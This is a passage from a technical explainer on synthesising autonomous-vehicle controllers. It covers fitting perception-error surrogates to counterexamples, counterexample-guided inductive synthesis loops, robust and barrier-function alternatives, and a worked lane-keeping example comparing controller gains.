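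The lower line must be as high as possible at d = 0.725 without passing above any point. It runs through (0.5, 0.10) and (0.8, 0.20), so the line is 0.10 + (d − 0.5)/3, and the total slack is 0.40 m.

At d = 0.7, the error lies between 0.10 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.17 and 0.35. Adding the true value gives the surrogate's set of estimates, about [0.87, 1.05].

The surrogate maps true states to estimates, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the opposite direction in their introduction, from an estimate to the true values that could have produced it. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) does work in that direction, building a set of likely true states from each estimate and passing that set to the controller. One can also invert the fitted model. An estimate of 0.9 m is possible only if 1.5d is at least 0.9 and d plus the lower line is at most 0.9, so the true deviation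 d lies between 0.6 and 0.725 m. In Ghosh and colleagues' method, however, the controller receives only the estimate, not this set.

A single outlier can distort the band. If the cluster also contained the point (0.7, −0.40), the best lower line would run through that point and (1.0, 0.50). At d = 0.5 it would allow an error of −1.0 m, although the only recorded error there is +0.10 m. Putting the outlier in its own cluster would make the set too narrow, because the smallest box around a single point has no width. The surrogate would then allow the error at exactly 0.7 m but not at 0.69 or 0.71 m. Interval predictor models may discard outliers, but doing so here would break the requirement that the sets contain every recorded estimate, and the discarded reading might be the one that caused the crash.

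The number of clusters is therefore a compromise. Ghosh and colleagues prefer few clusters and add more if the bands become too wide. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues faced a similar choice in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) when they divided the distance to an obstacle into intervals and estimated how often a detector recognises the obstacle in each. Wide intervals contain more data, but the detector's behaviour also varies more within them.

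### Correct readings and gaps between boxes

The lower line is above zero throughout the box, so the surrogate rules out correct readings everywhere between 0.5 and 1.0 m. At d = 0.7, for example, the fitted set does not contain 0.7. Accurate readings may be common in this range in safe runs, but the fit uses only counterexamples.

A surrogate that excludes the correct estimate can lead to a bad controller. The steering command contains the term p2·d̂, and in the surrogate d̂ is always at least 0.87 when d is 0.7. If p2 is just strong enough for an estimate of 0.87, the correction is about a fifth weaker when the estimate is right, and the synthesis program never tests that case. One remedy is to force every band to include zero error, which would widen the set at 0.7 m to [0.70, 1.05], almost twice its current width.

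Just outside the box, the surrogate has the opposite problem, because it assumes no error at all. At d = 0.45 the error set is {0}, so the estimate is exactly 0.45 m, while at d = 0.5 the estimate lies between 0.60 and 0.75 m. A real camera image hardly changes over those five centimetres, and the data give no reason to think the module becomes perfect there. The jump also leaves a gap in the estimates, since no true state in this surrogate produces an estimate of 0.55 m.

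The surrogate assumes zero error by default because a large error bound that applies everywhere can make the design problem unsolvable, as the 0.4 m bound did in lane keeping. Adding errors only around known failures limits the errors the controller must tolerate. If the module makes a dangerous error at 0.45 m, the falsifier may find it in the next round, and the new fit will include it. Until then, the controller relies on the untested assumption that perception is perfect there.

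In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) let the error bound grow with distance from the data. They assume that near each data point the error changes by at most S per unit change in the state. The error at a new state is then at most the error at a nearby data point plus S times the distance between them. In the invented cluster, the steepest change between two points is from 0.10 to 0.30 m over 0.1 m, so we take S = 2. The nearest data point to d = 0.45 m is 0.05 m away and has an error of 0.10 m, which gives a bound of 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.20 m. At d = 0.7 m, the tightest bound comes from the point at 0.8 m and is 0.20 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.40 m.

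| True deviation (m) | Estimates in the fitted surrogate (m) | Estimates with a bound that grows, S = 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | exactly 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.87 to 1.05 | 0.30 to 1.10 |

The growing bound allows correct readings and has no sudden edge, but at 0.7 m its range is more than four times as wide. It also depends on S, which Dean and colleagues estimate from dense extra samples around each data point, adding a margin for the gaps between samples. Four points would be far too few for this estimate. The assumption fails where the error jumps, for instance if a lane detector mistakes a crack in the road for the lane boundary.

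Another option is to keep the car away from states without data. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) estimates an error bound that holds with high probability in a "trusted domain" near the data, and its planner chooses only routes that stay inside that domain. Counterexamples alone would make a poor trusted domain for lane keeping, because a car that could rely on its perception only between 0.5 and 1.0 m from the centre could never enter the 0.3 m strip it has to reach. The designer would also need data from ordinary, safe driving.

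### A variable missing from the state

Suppose the cones are 30 m away, and the perception module outputs 15 m when the broken-down car next to them is orange but 30 m when the car is blue. The braking surrogate contains only distance and speed, so α maps both scenes to the same state, and h_M has to describe both outputs for that state.

The surrogate's estimates depend on the data and the clustering. Two clusters give estimates near 15 m and near 30 m. One cluster gives the whole range from 15 to 30 m, including readings that neither colour produces. If all the counterexamples contain orange cars, the surrogate includes only the short reading and excludes the correct one. A surrogate trace can also switch between the readings from one step to the next, as if the car kept changing colour.

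Ghosh and colleagues advise designers to include the colour in the state if the perception module is sensitive to it, although their braking surrogate leaves it out. f_M can then keep the colour constant during a run, which prevents the impossible switching between colours. The controller must still be safe for both colours because it receives only the estimate.

Including colour also limits each cluster's box to a range of colours. If every counterexample had an orange car, a red car would fall outside the boxes, and the surrogate would treat its effect on perception as zero. Leaving colour out is more cautious because it applies the errors found with orange cars to cars of every colour.

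The fit does not show which variables are missing. A wide band, or two overlapping clusters with very different errors, hints that something outside x_M affects the estimate, but an erratic module could produce the same pattern. Other methods also depend on human judgement to choose the variables. Miao and colleagues, whose method corrects perception while the car is driving, rely on experts to name the most important environmental factors.

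### Errors that last

In the surrogate, the estimate at one step does not restrict the estimate at the next. At d = 0.7, the estimate can be 0.87 m and then 1.05 m, even if the car has barely moved. With p2 = −0.8, this changes the steering command by about 0.15 from one step to the next. In reality, two nearly identical images usually lead to similar estimates. The synthesis program may therefore reject controllers that fail when errors jump back and forth but would work on the road.

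Choosing the error freely at each step covers errors that last, since the same error can recur at every step. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) also considers the worst case, checking a given controller against the most damaging sequence of perception errors.

A probabilistic error model has to represent how errors persist from frame to frame. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in five given consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6%. A car that can tolerate one missed frame but not five would look safe under the first assumption and dangerous under the second.

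*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) models such dropouts with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous frame was a miss. In simulation, a car followed another vehicle to a red light while its perception lost track of that vehicle for some frames. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, model missed detections with a Markov chain and add random measurement noise separately. They can then design a controller with a proven limit on the average squared deviation from the desired motion. The average can stay within this limit even if a few runs end in a crash, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' surrogate requires every trace to be safe.

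Choosing the estimate freely from the fitted set does not help if the estimate depends on earlier images. Many perception modules smooth their output over several frames, so after a sharp swerve the estimate lags behind the true deviation. Cars with the same d and θ_Δ can therefore have different errors depending on how they got there. The fitted sets cover the lags in the recorded runs, but a different manoeuvre could produce a larger one. Adding the previous estimate to x_M would let the surrogate represent this dependence, but would give it another variable.

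### Neither an over-approximation nor a replacement

A guaranteed over-approximation would contain the module's estimate for every simulator state, not only the recorded ones:

h_S(x_S) ∈ h_M(α(x_S)) for all x_S

With such a surrogate, safety would carry over to the simulator. The initial state of any simulator run has a counterpart in the surrogate. The surrogate allows the same estimate, so the controller takes the same action, and f_M allows the matching next state. Repeating this argument reproduces the whole run in the surrogate. If every surrogate trace is safe, so is the simulator run, provided that φ_M covers everything in φ_S.

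The fit checks the condition only at recorded points. Ghosh and colleagues expect the surrogate to reproduce the simulator's behaviour in the limit, as the data cover more of it, but they consider collecting that much data impractical. Methods with firmer guarantees also need the stronger condition. Leeman and colleagues, for example, guarantee safety only "given a valid overbound" on the perception error.

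Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 detector outputs in a driving simulator and used them to predict the probability that an automatic braking system would avoid a collision. When they built the model from the observed detection rates alone, its predicted range never included the true probability, whatever the width of the distance intervals. The ranges did include it once they widened the rates to allow for sampling error and for variation within each interval.

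Perception error models, unlike the fitted surrogate, are meant to replace the perception module in testing. *CoPEM* (2022) describes them as taking the true state of a simulated world and returning a perceived one, with some objects missing and others in slightly wrong positions. A simulator can then test a driving program without rendering images. Such a model has to produce particular errors at realistic frequencies. The surrogate does not model frequencies, and after each round of synthesis the falsifier uses the real module and rendered images again.

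In some verification research, a "perception surrogate" is a model that replaces the camera and generates images for the neural network under test. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out a weakness of earlier versions, whose images depend on random internal variables with no physical meaning. Nobody knows what range these variables should have, so researchers choose a wide one, and the verifier has to consider many images that the real system would never produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead uses a few physically meaningful variables, whose ranges correspond to actual conditions. Ghosh and colleagues' surrogate leaves out images, which makes it small enough for a synthesis program to search for p1 and p2.

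## Synthesising a controller and repeating the loop

Once the surrogate exists, the synthesis program has to solve the following problem:

find p such that every surrogate trace produced with p meets φ_M

In logical notation this begins ∃p ∀ξ_M, "there exists a p such that for all surrogate traces". Finding a suitable p for each trace separately would be easier, but nobody knows beforehand which errors the car will meet. The robustness value turns the same problem into an optimisation:

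maximise over p the smallest robustness value of any surrogate trace

If the result is positive, the p that reaches it makes every trace safe.

A reduced version of lane keeping can be solved by hand. A car starts with a deviation d of up to 0.4 m from the centre and receives one estimate, d̂ = d + e, where the error e is at most 0.1 m in either direction. It makes one sideways correction of p·d̂ and has to end up within 0.3 m of the centre. Its new deviation is d − p·d̂ = (1 − p)d − p·e, whose worst size is 0.4 − 0.3p for p between 0 and 1, and 0.5p − 0.4 for larger p. Every p from 1/3 to 1.4 is safe. The best choice is p = 1, where the car ends at most 0.1 m off centre and the robustness value is at least 0.2. There is no such formula for several seconds of driving with fitted error sets, so the synthesis program has to search.

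### Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis

The search method comes from computer programming. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues let programmers leave holes in a program and describe the correct output with a second, simpler program. Filling the holes is also a "there exists, for all" problem, because the synthesiser must find constants that make both programs agree on every input.

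Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) alternates between two solvers. The first searches for constants that work for a short list of inputs. The second searches for any input on which those constants fail and adds it to the list. The process repeats until the second solver finds no such input.

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a small example in which x times an unknown constant must equal x + x. Suppose the list contains only x = 0. Every constant works for that input, so the first candidate might be 5. The second solver finds that 5 fails for x = 3, because 3 × 5 is 15 but 3 + 3 is 6. With x = 3 on the list, only the constant 2 remains, and it works for every input.

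CEGIS relies on the hypothesis that a few inputs are enough to determine the solution. Solar-Lezama presents this as an observation about typical programs, and for some programs the search may have to go through every input. The hypothesis held for the encryption standard AES, where the synthesiser found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after about 600 candidates.

In the reduced lane-keeping problem, surrogate traces take the place of inputs, and three of them are enough:

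| Candidate p | Unsafe trace: start, error (m) | Final deviation (m) | Values of p that make this trace safe | Values of p still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 1.75 | 0.25 to 1.75 |
| 1.75 | 0.4, +0.1 | −0.475 | 0.20 to 1.40 | 0.25 to 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.4, −0.1 | 0.325 | 0.33 to 2.33 | 0.33 to 1.40 |

The surrogate allows infinitely many traces, but these three rule out exactly the unsafe values of p. Each one rules out a whole range of values because the formula gives the final deviation that any other p would have produced from the same start and error.

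*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes CEGIS as one form of oracle-guided inductive synthesis, in which a learner proposes candidates and queries an oracle. Methods in this family differ in the queries that the oracle can answer. A correctness query returns either a counterexample or confirmation that the candidate is correct. A counterexample query is weaker, because finding no counterexample does not prove that none exists. CEGIS needs only counterexample queries, so a falsifier can serve as its oracle.

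Jha and Seshia also ask when such a loop ends. If there are finitely many candidates and each answer adds new information, the loop must end, but it may need many counterexamples. For at least one target, it needs at least as many as the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out any candidate in the class. With infinitely many candidates, the loop is not guaranteed to end.

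### The inner loop

Ghosh and colleagues use CEGIS within each round to choose p for the current surrogate. They search for p by following a gradient from random starting points, and build the test of each candidate on VerifAI's falsification engine. They leave out the other details, but a standard version would work like this:

1. Start with a short list of surrogate traces.
2. Pick a random p and adjust it in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the lowest robustness value on the list. If the search gets stuck below zero, restart from another random p.
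3. Search the surrogate for an unsafe trace under the new p.
4. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise return p.
5. If no restart produces a p that makes the listed traces safe, report failure.

The restarts are necessary because following the gradient leads only to the nearest peak, and a higher one may lie elsewhere. They don't make the search exhaustive, so a failure report doesn't prove that no suitable p exists.

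The errors in a trace added to the list may not be possible under a different p, because changing p changes the car's path, and the surrogate's error set depends on where the car is. One solution is to store each estimate's relative position between the lower and upper lines, for example a quarter of the way up, and recalculate the estimate for the new path.

This version stops at the first p that passes. In the reduced problem it could return p = 0.34, which leaves a margin of 2 mm, while p = 1 leaves 20 cm. In the braking example, many values of p satisfied the first surrogate, and the synthesis program picked one of them. Maximising the smallest robustness value instead takes longer but leaves some room for errors that the surrogate omits.

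### The outer loop

The outer loop is the cycle outlined in the first section. It decides which surrogate the inner loop works on, and it has three exits:

1. Run the inner loop on the current surrogate. **If it finds no controller, stop and report failure.**
2. Run the falsifier on the new controller in the full simulator. **If it finds no counterexample within its search budget, stop and report success.**
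3. Add the new counterexamples to a collection that keeps all the earlier ones.
4. Fit a new perception relation h_M to the whole collection. **If the surrogate is the same as before, stop and report failure.** Otherwise return to step 1.

Both loops propose, test and learn from failures, but they test different things:

| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Tests p on | the surrogate | the simulator, with rendered images and the real perception module |
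| Counterexample | a surrogate trace, whose estimates the real module may never produce | a simulator trace, whose estimates the module did produce |
| After a counterexample | a new p for the same surrogate | a new surrogate, then a new p |
| Cost of one test | evaluating simple formulas | running a full simulation |

The first exit can occur because the controller is too simple to cope with the errors, the gradient search missed a good p, or the fitted sets are wider than the real errors. In the last case, more clusters could help.

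Ghosh and colleagues state the goal of the outer loop as finding a surrogate and a p such that, if all surrogate traces are safe, all simulator traces are safe too. Taken literally, any p that fails on its surrogate meets this condition, because the "if" part is false. The inner loop addresses this by accepting only values of p that appear safe on the surrogate. The falsifier tests only some of the possible runs, so the success exit does not prove that all simulator traces are safe.

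### Why a rejected controller should not return

Ghosh and colleagues do not prove that the outer loop makes progress, but a short argument shows that it cannot propose the same p twice under these conditions:

- The surrogate's initial states include α(x_S(0)) for every initial simulator state x_S(0).
- The dynamics f_M cover every transition in the simulator.
- h_M contains every recorded estimate at the corresponding state.
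- Any trace that violates φ_S also violates φ_M once α has reduced its states.
- The inner loop is sound, meaning that it returns p only if every surrogate trace is safe.

Suppose the falsifier finds a counterexample for p. By the first three conditions, the new surrogate can reproduce it step by step, because the same estimates lead to the same actions and to matching states. The counterexample violates φ_S, so by the fourth condition the surrogate trace violates φ_M. The new surrogate therefore has an unsafe trace under p, and a sound inner loop cannot return p. The same holds in every later round, because the collection keeps the counterexample and each new fit has to include its estimates.

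The argument also explains the third exit. If the surrogate stays the same after a counterexample, the old surrogate already contained an unsafe trace under p, yet the inner loop accepted p, which cannot happen if the five conditions hold. An unchanged surrogate is therefore a sign that one of them fails, and fitting more perception data may not help. The inner search may have missed a failure, f_M may be too simple, or the specification φ_M may be too weak, as in the braking example, where it leaves out the car behind.

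### Why the loop may still run forever

Ruling out one p at a time makes little progress when p can take any value in a continuous range. After rejecting p2 = −0.8, the loop could try −0.79, then −0.789, and so on without ever repeating a value.

A counterexample often also rules out nearby values of p, but the fitted surrogate does not guarantee this. A slightly different p sends the car through slightly different states. The smallest box around a cluster touches its outermost recorded states, so a small change can take the car outside the box, where the surrogate treats perception as perfect. The replayed trace then no longer includes the error that caused the failure.

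The loop would have to end if every counterexample ruled out a neighbourhood of fixed size. Suppose p1 and p2 both lie between −5 and 0, and each failure rules out all pairs within 0.1 of the rejected pair in both parameters. The range divides into 50 × 50 squares with sides of 0.1, and each square can contain at most one rejected pair, so the loop can reject at most 2,500 pairs. The loop would also have to end if p could take only finitely many values, but steps of 0.01 over the same range give 251,001 pairs, which is far too many to be a useful limit on the number of rounds. In practice, both driving examples ended after a few rounds.

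The soundness condition is also doubtful. The inner loop's search for unsafe surrogate traces can miss some, so it could propose a rejected p again. A simple precaution is to put the recorded simulator counterexamples on the inner loop's list from the start. If the other conditions hold, replaying a counterexample with the rejected p reproduces the failure, however weak the rest of the search is. This prevents exact repetition, but the loop could still try endless slightly different controllers.

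### Robust control with bounded error

Other methods assume more about perception errors in advance and can therefore prove guarantees about the controller. Dean and colleagues (2019) assume known linear dynamics and an error that grows at a limited rate S with distance from the training data. The difficulty is that errors push the car away from this data, where its perception gets worse and causes further errors.

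Let R be the largest error on the training data, and D₀ the distance that the car would stray from the data with perfect perception. The controller's sensitivity Φ is the extra distance that a unit of perception error can cause. The car's distance D from the data and its perception error e then satisfy two inequalities:

D ≤ D₀ + Φ·e

e ≤ R + S·D

Combining them gives e ≤ (R + S·D₀)/(1 − S·Φ), as long as S·Φ is less than 1. (The published bound leaves out the S in front of D₀, apparently by mistake.) The car also has to stay within the radius r where the growth rate S applies, which requires

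Φ ≤ (1 − D₀/r)/(S + R/r)

With D₀ = 0.1 m, R = 0.05 m, r = 0.5 m and S = 0.5, a controller with Φ = 1 meets the condition. The error stays below 0.2 m and the car stays within 0.3 m of the data. With S = 2, the value in the invented lane-keeping cluster, Φ can be at most about 0.38. A controller that reacts this little to perception errors also follows its route less closely.

Dean and colleagues show that some of this caution is unavoidable. For one class of systems, whenever Φ reaches 1/S, some error function with slope S stops the system from settling at its target. They also tested the method with camera images in 200 runs of the driving simulator CARLA. Controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data, while two standard designs without it left that region, and perception and control then both failed.

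They also warn that data collected with one controller may not represent the images the next controller will encounter. This applies to the outer loop too, so the falsifier has to test every new controller in the simulator, even if the surrogate fits all the earlier data.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the set of safe states and zero at its edge. The controller may let h fall, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does, so the car never crosses the edge. A safety filter enforces this rule while the car is driving by replacing each of the controller's actions with the closest permitted one.

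*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) applies the rule to the estimated state and adds a margin proportional to a known error bound ε. It assumes that the action enters the dynamics linearly, that the sensor reading determines the true state uniquely, and that the quantities in the rule change at limited rates. If some action always satisfies the stricter rule and the controller varies smoothly enough, a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

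Suppose a car can set its speed directly and must stay at least 2 m from some cones. Its safety margin is h = D − 2, where D is the true distance to the cones in metres, and h may fall at a rate of at most 0.5h per second. With exact perception, the speed limit is 0.5(D − 2). If the estimated distance D̂ can be wrong by up to 3 m, the limit becomes 0.5(D̂ − 5), so at an estimated 22 m it drops from 10 to 8.5 m/s. With an error of up to 15 m, the limit at the same estimate is 2.5 m/s.

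The margin can also leave no permitted action. At an estimated 4 m with ε = 3 m, the limit is −0.5 m/s, so the rule requires the car to reverse, although a car still in the safe set would stay there if it stopped. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) makes the general point that an ordinary barrier function may have no measurement-robust counterpart, especially when errors are large.

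In the 2020 experiments, a simulated Segway had to keep its pitch within limits while its pitch reading was off by 0.2. The robust filter kept it in the safe set, but the ordinary filter let it leave. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and pitch. The run with the robust filter was safe in that test, but the theorem did not strictly cover it because the largest error was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2.

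The bound is harder to defend when images differ from the training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) therefore increases the margin when the perception module's estimated uncertainty is higher, for example when several networks trained for the same task disagree. It multiplies this uncertainty by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in a calibration set, after removing outliers. Tests on a simulated race car and four-legged robot are offered as empirical assurance. The margin would be too small if the perception error were large but the estimated uncertainty low.

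*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes a related filter that keeps the system in its safe set as long as the measurement error stays below a threshold. The filter's two tuning parameters do not adjust to the size of the error. Rober and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle, with 1,000 runs per setting. At the larger of the two error levels they report results for, 15.5% of runs were unsafe with one choice of parameters and 3.8% with another. With an ordinary filter, 17.7% were unsafe. They did not test the original 2020 method.

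A stricter filter looks for one action that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. It had no unsafe runs, but 2% of runs failed to reach the goal in time. If the obstacle could be on either side of the quadrotor's path, no single steering direction is safe in both cases. Rober and colleagues propose two compromises, and neither had unsafe runs or timeouts at that level. The faster one uses a learned margin and has no formal guarantee.

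### Feedback for missed detections and noise

Yan and colleagues apply their random model of missed detections and noise to adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Perception has a normal mode and a mode in which the distance reading is missing. The designer has to know the noise level and the rates of switching between the two modes. The controller has to know which mode is active, and it receives the relative speed in both.

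The synthesis program chooses separate parameters for each mode. With normal perception, the acceleration is −2.61 times the measured distance error minus 1.76 times the measured relative speed. A car that is 1 m too close therefore brakes at 2.61 m/s² if the speeds match. When the distance measurement is missing, the acceleration is −2.52 times the relative speed, so the car can match the other vehicle's speed but cannot correct the distance.

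To prove that the combination works, Yan and colleagues use a function that measures the size of the deviation, with different weights in each mode. They require its expected value to fall whenever the deviation is large, after accounting for possible switches between modes. A change of variables and some added restrictions make the search for parameters a convex problem, in which every local optimum is also global, so standard solvers can handle it without random restarts. Because of the restrictions, the method may find no solution even when a suitable controller exists.

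The guaranteed limit on the average squared deviation also limits the chance of a large deviation at any one moment. If the average were at most 1 m² and a collision required the distance to shrink by 5 m, the chance of such a deviation at a given moment would be at most 1/25, or 4%. The chance of a collision at some point during a long drive could be much higher.

In simulation, Yan and colleagues compared the method with a standard car-following model, a rule-based controller and a learned one. Their switching rates imply that the distance measurement was missing about 11% of the time in the first test, where all four controllers settled at the set distance. In the hardest test, the measurement was missing about 43% of the time and the vehicle ahead kept changing speed. Only the new controller still kept the distance under control, and some runs with the others ended in collisions.

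These results depend on the perception errors being of the kind the model assumes. Yan and colleagues note that switching rates may change with weather, traffic and light, and that their model leaves out persistent bias. One example of persistent bias is a distance estimate that stays 15 m too short, as in the braking example. The counterexample-guided loop can add this bias to the surrogate without knowing how often it occurs, provided that the falsifier finds a run in which it leads to a safety violation.

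## Lane keeping worked through

Lane keeping is the simpler of Ghosh and colleagues' two tests. Its controller has two parameters, the gains p1 and p2. The first pair was p1 = −0.5 and p2 = −0.8, and the final pair was p1 = −3.93 and p2 = −0.63.

### The set-up

The car drives in Webots, a robot simulator with its own physics engine and renderer. The road is straight, and these are the starting ranges and requirements:

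| | At the start | Throughout the run | At some moment within 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation d | at most 0.4 m | at most 1 m | at most 0.3 m |
| Relative orientation θ_Δ | at most 0.25 rad (14°) | no limit | at most 0.1 rad (6°) |
| Speed | 15 to 25 km/h | no limit | no limit |

At these speeds the car covers between 17 and 28 m in four seconds.

The perception module uses a conventional lane detector that Filippo Grazioli had posted online, with no neural network. The surrogate treats speed and orientation as exact, so the fitting program only has to model the error in d̂. Ghosh and colleagues fit this error as a function of d and θ_Δ alone. They left out speed, though it is also part of the surrogate's state, because the module works from a single image, which does not depend on how fast the car is going. This assumption is reasonable for sharp rendered images but less so for a real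 camera, because of motion blur.

### From the first gains to the last

The first surrogate assumed perfect perception, and the synthesis program returned (−0.5, −0.8). The controller then met the specification in many simulations with uniformly random settings. A designer who had run only these random tests would have accepted it. VerifAI used Bayesian optimisation to find a set of corner cases in which the controller failed.

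The paper says that the loop ended after "a couple of iterations". According to a project poster by Ghosh and colleagues, the final gains came from the fifth iteration. By then the collection held 11 counterexample traces, and VerifAI found no more. Eleven traces is a small number for fitting a model of a vision system, but each trace provides many data points, one per time step. Neither the paper nor the poster gives the gains from the three intermediate iterations or the number of simulations in the last search.

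The large errors in these traces occurred when the car was away from the centre or at an angle to the road, so a car that starts at the edge of the permitted range gets its worst estimates when it most needs to steer back.

An earlier Webots experiment suggests one way such errors arise. In *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghosh (2019) had a car follow another at up to 10 km/h while staying within 0.5 m of the lane centre. The car could start at an angle of up to 45° to the road. In one failure, it started 45° to the left, which made the right-hand lane marking look smaller and farther away, and the car in front hid that marking completely. The image processing then mistook the left marking for the middle one, and the car left its lane. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (2019), which reports the same experiment,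 adds that the other car's shadow can hide a marking.

In that experiment, 445 of 2,964 random scenarios were unsafe in the simulator although a simple model of the car had predicted that they would be safe. The second car and the wider range of starting angles probably explain much of the difference from the later experiment, where random runs revealed no failures. Ghosh also handled the errors differently, by taking 0.34 m off each side of the corridor that the model had to stay in. That leaves 0.16 m on each side of the centre, less than the 0.2 m by which the car could start off centre. A uniform margin has the same drawback as the uniform error bounds discussed earlier.

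### A linear model of the steering

Ghosh and colleagues explain the final gains by noting that the error in d is large compared with the error in θ_Δ, so the controller is safe only if |p2| is small relative to |p1|. A linear model, which is not part of their analysis, illustrates how this could work. It assumes a wheelbase L of 2.8 m because their paper does not state one.

The starting point is the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. It is standard in textbooks, and Astrom and Murray (2019), in *Vehicle steering*, use it as a running example. For small angles it reduces to two rules. For each metre travelled, the deviation changes by θ_Δ, and θ_Δ changes by the steering angle divided by L. Substituting the steering command p1·θ_Δ + p2·d̂, with d̂ = d + e, gives

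d″ + (|p1|/L)·d′ + (|p2|/L)·d = −(|p2|/L)·e

where each prime stands for a rate of change per metre travelled, and both gains are negative. The same equation describes a weight on a spring. The gain |p2| acts as the spring that pulls the car towards the centre, |p1| acts as the damper that slows its sideways motion, and the perception error e moves the point towards which the spring pulls. Speed does not appear, so a faster car follows the same path in less time.

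The damping ratio determines whether the car swings past the centre:

ζ = |p1| / (2√(L·|p2|))

A car released off centre and parallel to the road overshoots if ζ is below 1, and approaches the centre without crossing it if ζ is 1 or more. The first gains give ζ ≈ 0.17 and the final gains about 1.48. The assumed wheelbase has little effect on these values, which become 0.17 and 1.52 with the 2.64 m that Lee (2026) uses in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*.

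With perfect perception, both pairs of gains are safe in this model. A car that starts 0.4 m off centre, pointing 0.25 rad outwards, deviates by at most 0.58 m with the first gains and 0.50 m with the final ones. At 15 km/h, it reaches the target region in about 1.5 seconds with the first gains and 1.1 seconds with the final ones. The synthesis program therefore could not rule out the first pair while its surrogate contained no perception errors.

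### How a small error becomes a large deviation

With ζ ≈ 0.17, each swing carries the car past the point it is heading for by 59% of the distance it started from. Suppose the car is on the centre line, pointing straight, and the estimate is 0.3 m too far to the left. The controller steers right, towards a point 0.3 m from the true centre, and the car overshoots to 0.48 m. If the error now changes sign, the car heads for a point 0.3 m to the left. It has 0.78 m to go, overshoots by 59% of that and ends up 0.76 m to the left. If the error keeps changing sign at the end of each swing, the deviation continues to grow:

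| Distance travelled (m) | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation with the first gains (m) | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

The limit is about 3.8 times the error. This factor is (1 + M)/(1 − M), where M is the overshoot fraction, 0.59 here. No other sequence of errors of at most 0.3 m is worse from this start. The car's offset exceeds 1 m after 24 m of road, which takes 3.4 seconds at 25 km/h. At 15 km/h, the car would not cover 24 m in four seconds.

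The final gains produce no overshoot that a varying error could amplify, so the factor is exactly 1. A car that starts on the centre line and parallel to the road never deviates by more than 0.3 m, however the error varies. From the difficult start described above, the worst-case deviation is 0.53 m.

Changing one gain at a time shows which change matters:

| p1 | p2 | Damping ratio | Largest deviation from errors up to 0.3 m |
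|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.17 | 1.15 m |
| −0.5 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 1.03 m |
| −3.93 | −0.8 | 1.31 | 0.30 m |
| −3.93 | −0.63 | 1.48 | 0.30 m |

In this model, almost all of the improvement in robustness comes from the stronger reaction to heading (|p1| rose almost eightfold). The cut in |p2| contributed little.

Errors that change sign at exactly the wrong moments may seem contrived. The surrogate does allow them wherever its fitted sets contain errors in both directions, so the synthesis program had to guard against them. But a more ordinary error could do similar damage. Suppose the estimate is too far to the left by c metres for every radian that the car points to the right, and the reverse when it points to the left. The steering command becomes

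(p1 + |p2|·c)·θ_Δ + p2·d

and the error cancels part of the damping. None is left once c reaches |p1|/|p2|, and beyond that the swings grow by themselves. For the first gains this ratio is 0.625 m per radian, so an error of only 16 cm at the largest starting angle is enough. For the final gains it is 6.2 m per radian, or an error of about 1.6 m at the same angle. This is close to Ghosh and colleagues' own explanation, since what matters here is the size of |p2| relative to |p1|. The car in the earlier experiment erred in the harmful direction: it pointed left, and the module placed the lane centre too far to the left, which means that it placed the car too far to the right.

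Either mechanism would explain the failures, and so might something else. A car that fails in this way should first swing from side to side, so the paths of the 11 counterexamples could reveal the cause, but the published plot shows only the errors.

### Errors that no choice of gains removes

If the error e is constant, the car settles where θ_Δ and d̂ are both zero, so d = −e. This offset doesn't depend on the gains, so a constant error of 0.3 m shifts the car by 0.3 m with either pair.

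The final gains do slightly worse than the first on one requirement. From the difficult start, a constant error can pull the car towards a point 0.3 m from the centre on the same side. With this error at 15 km/h, the final controller brings the car to 0.32 m in four seconds, just outside the target region. The first controller swings past the 0.3 m mark and is briefly inside the region and parallel to the road. It passes because the specification only requires the car to reach the region, not to stay there.

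The final controller's success in Webots therefore depends on the perception module as well as on the gains. The perception errors shrink as the car nears the centre and straightens out, so a large bias 0.4 m from the centre mostly disappears as the car gets closer. If the module had a lasting bias of more than 0.3 m, the controller would fail for any p1 and p2.

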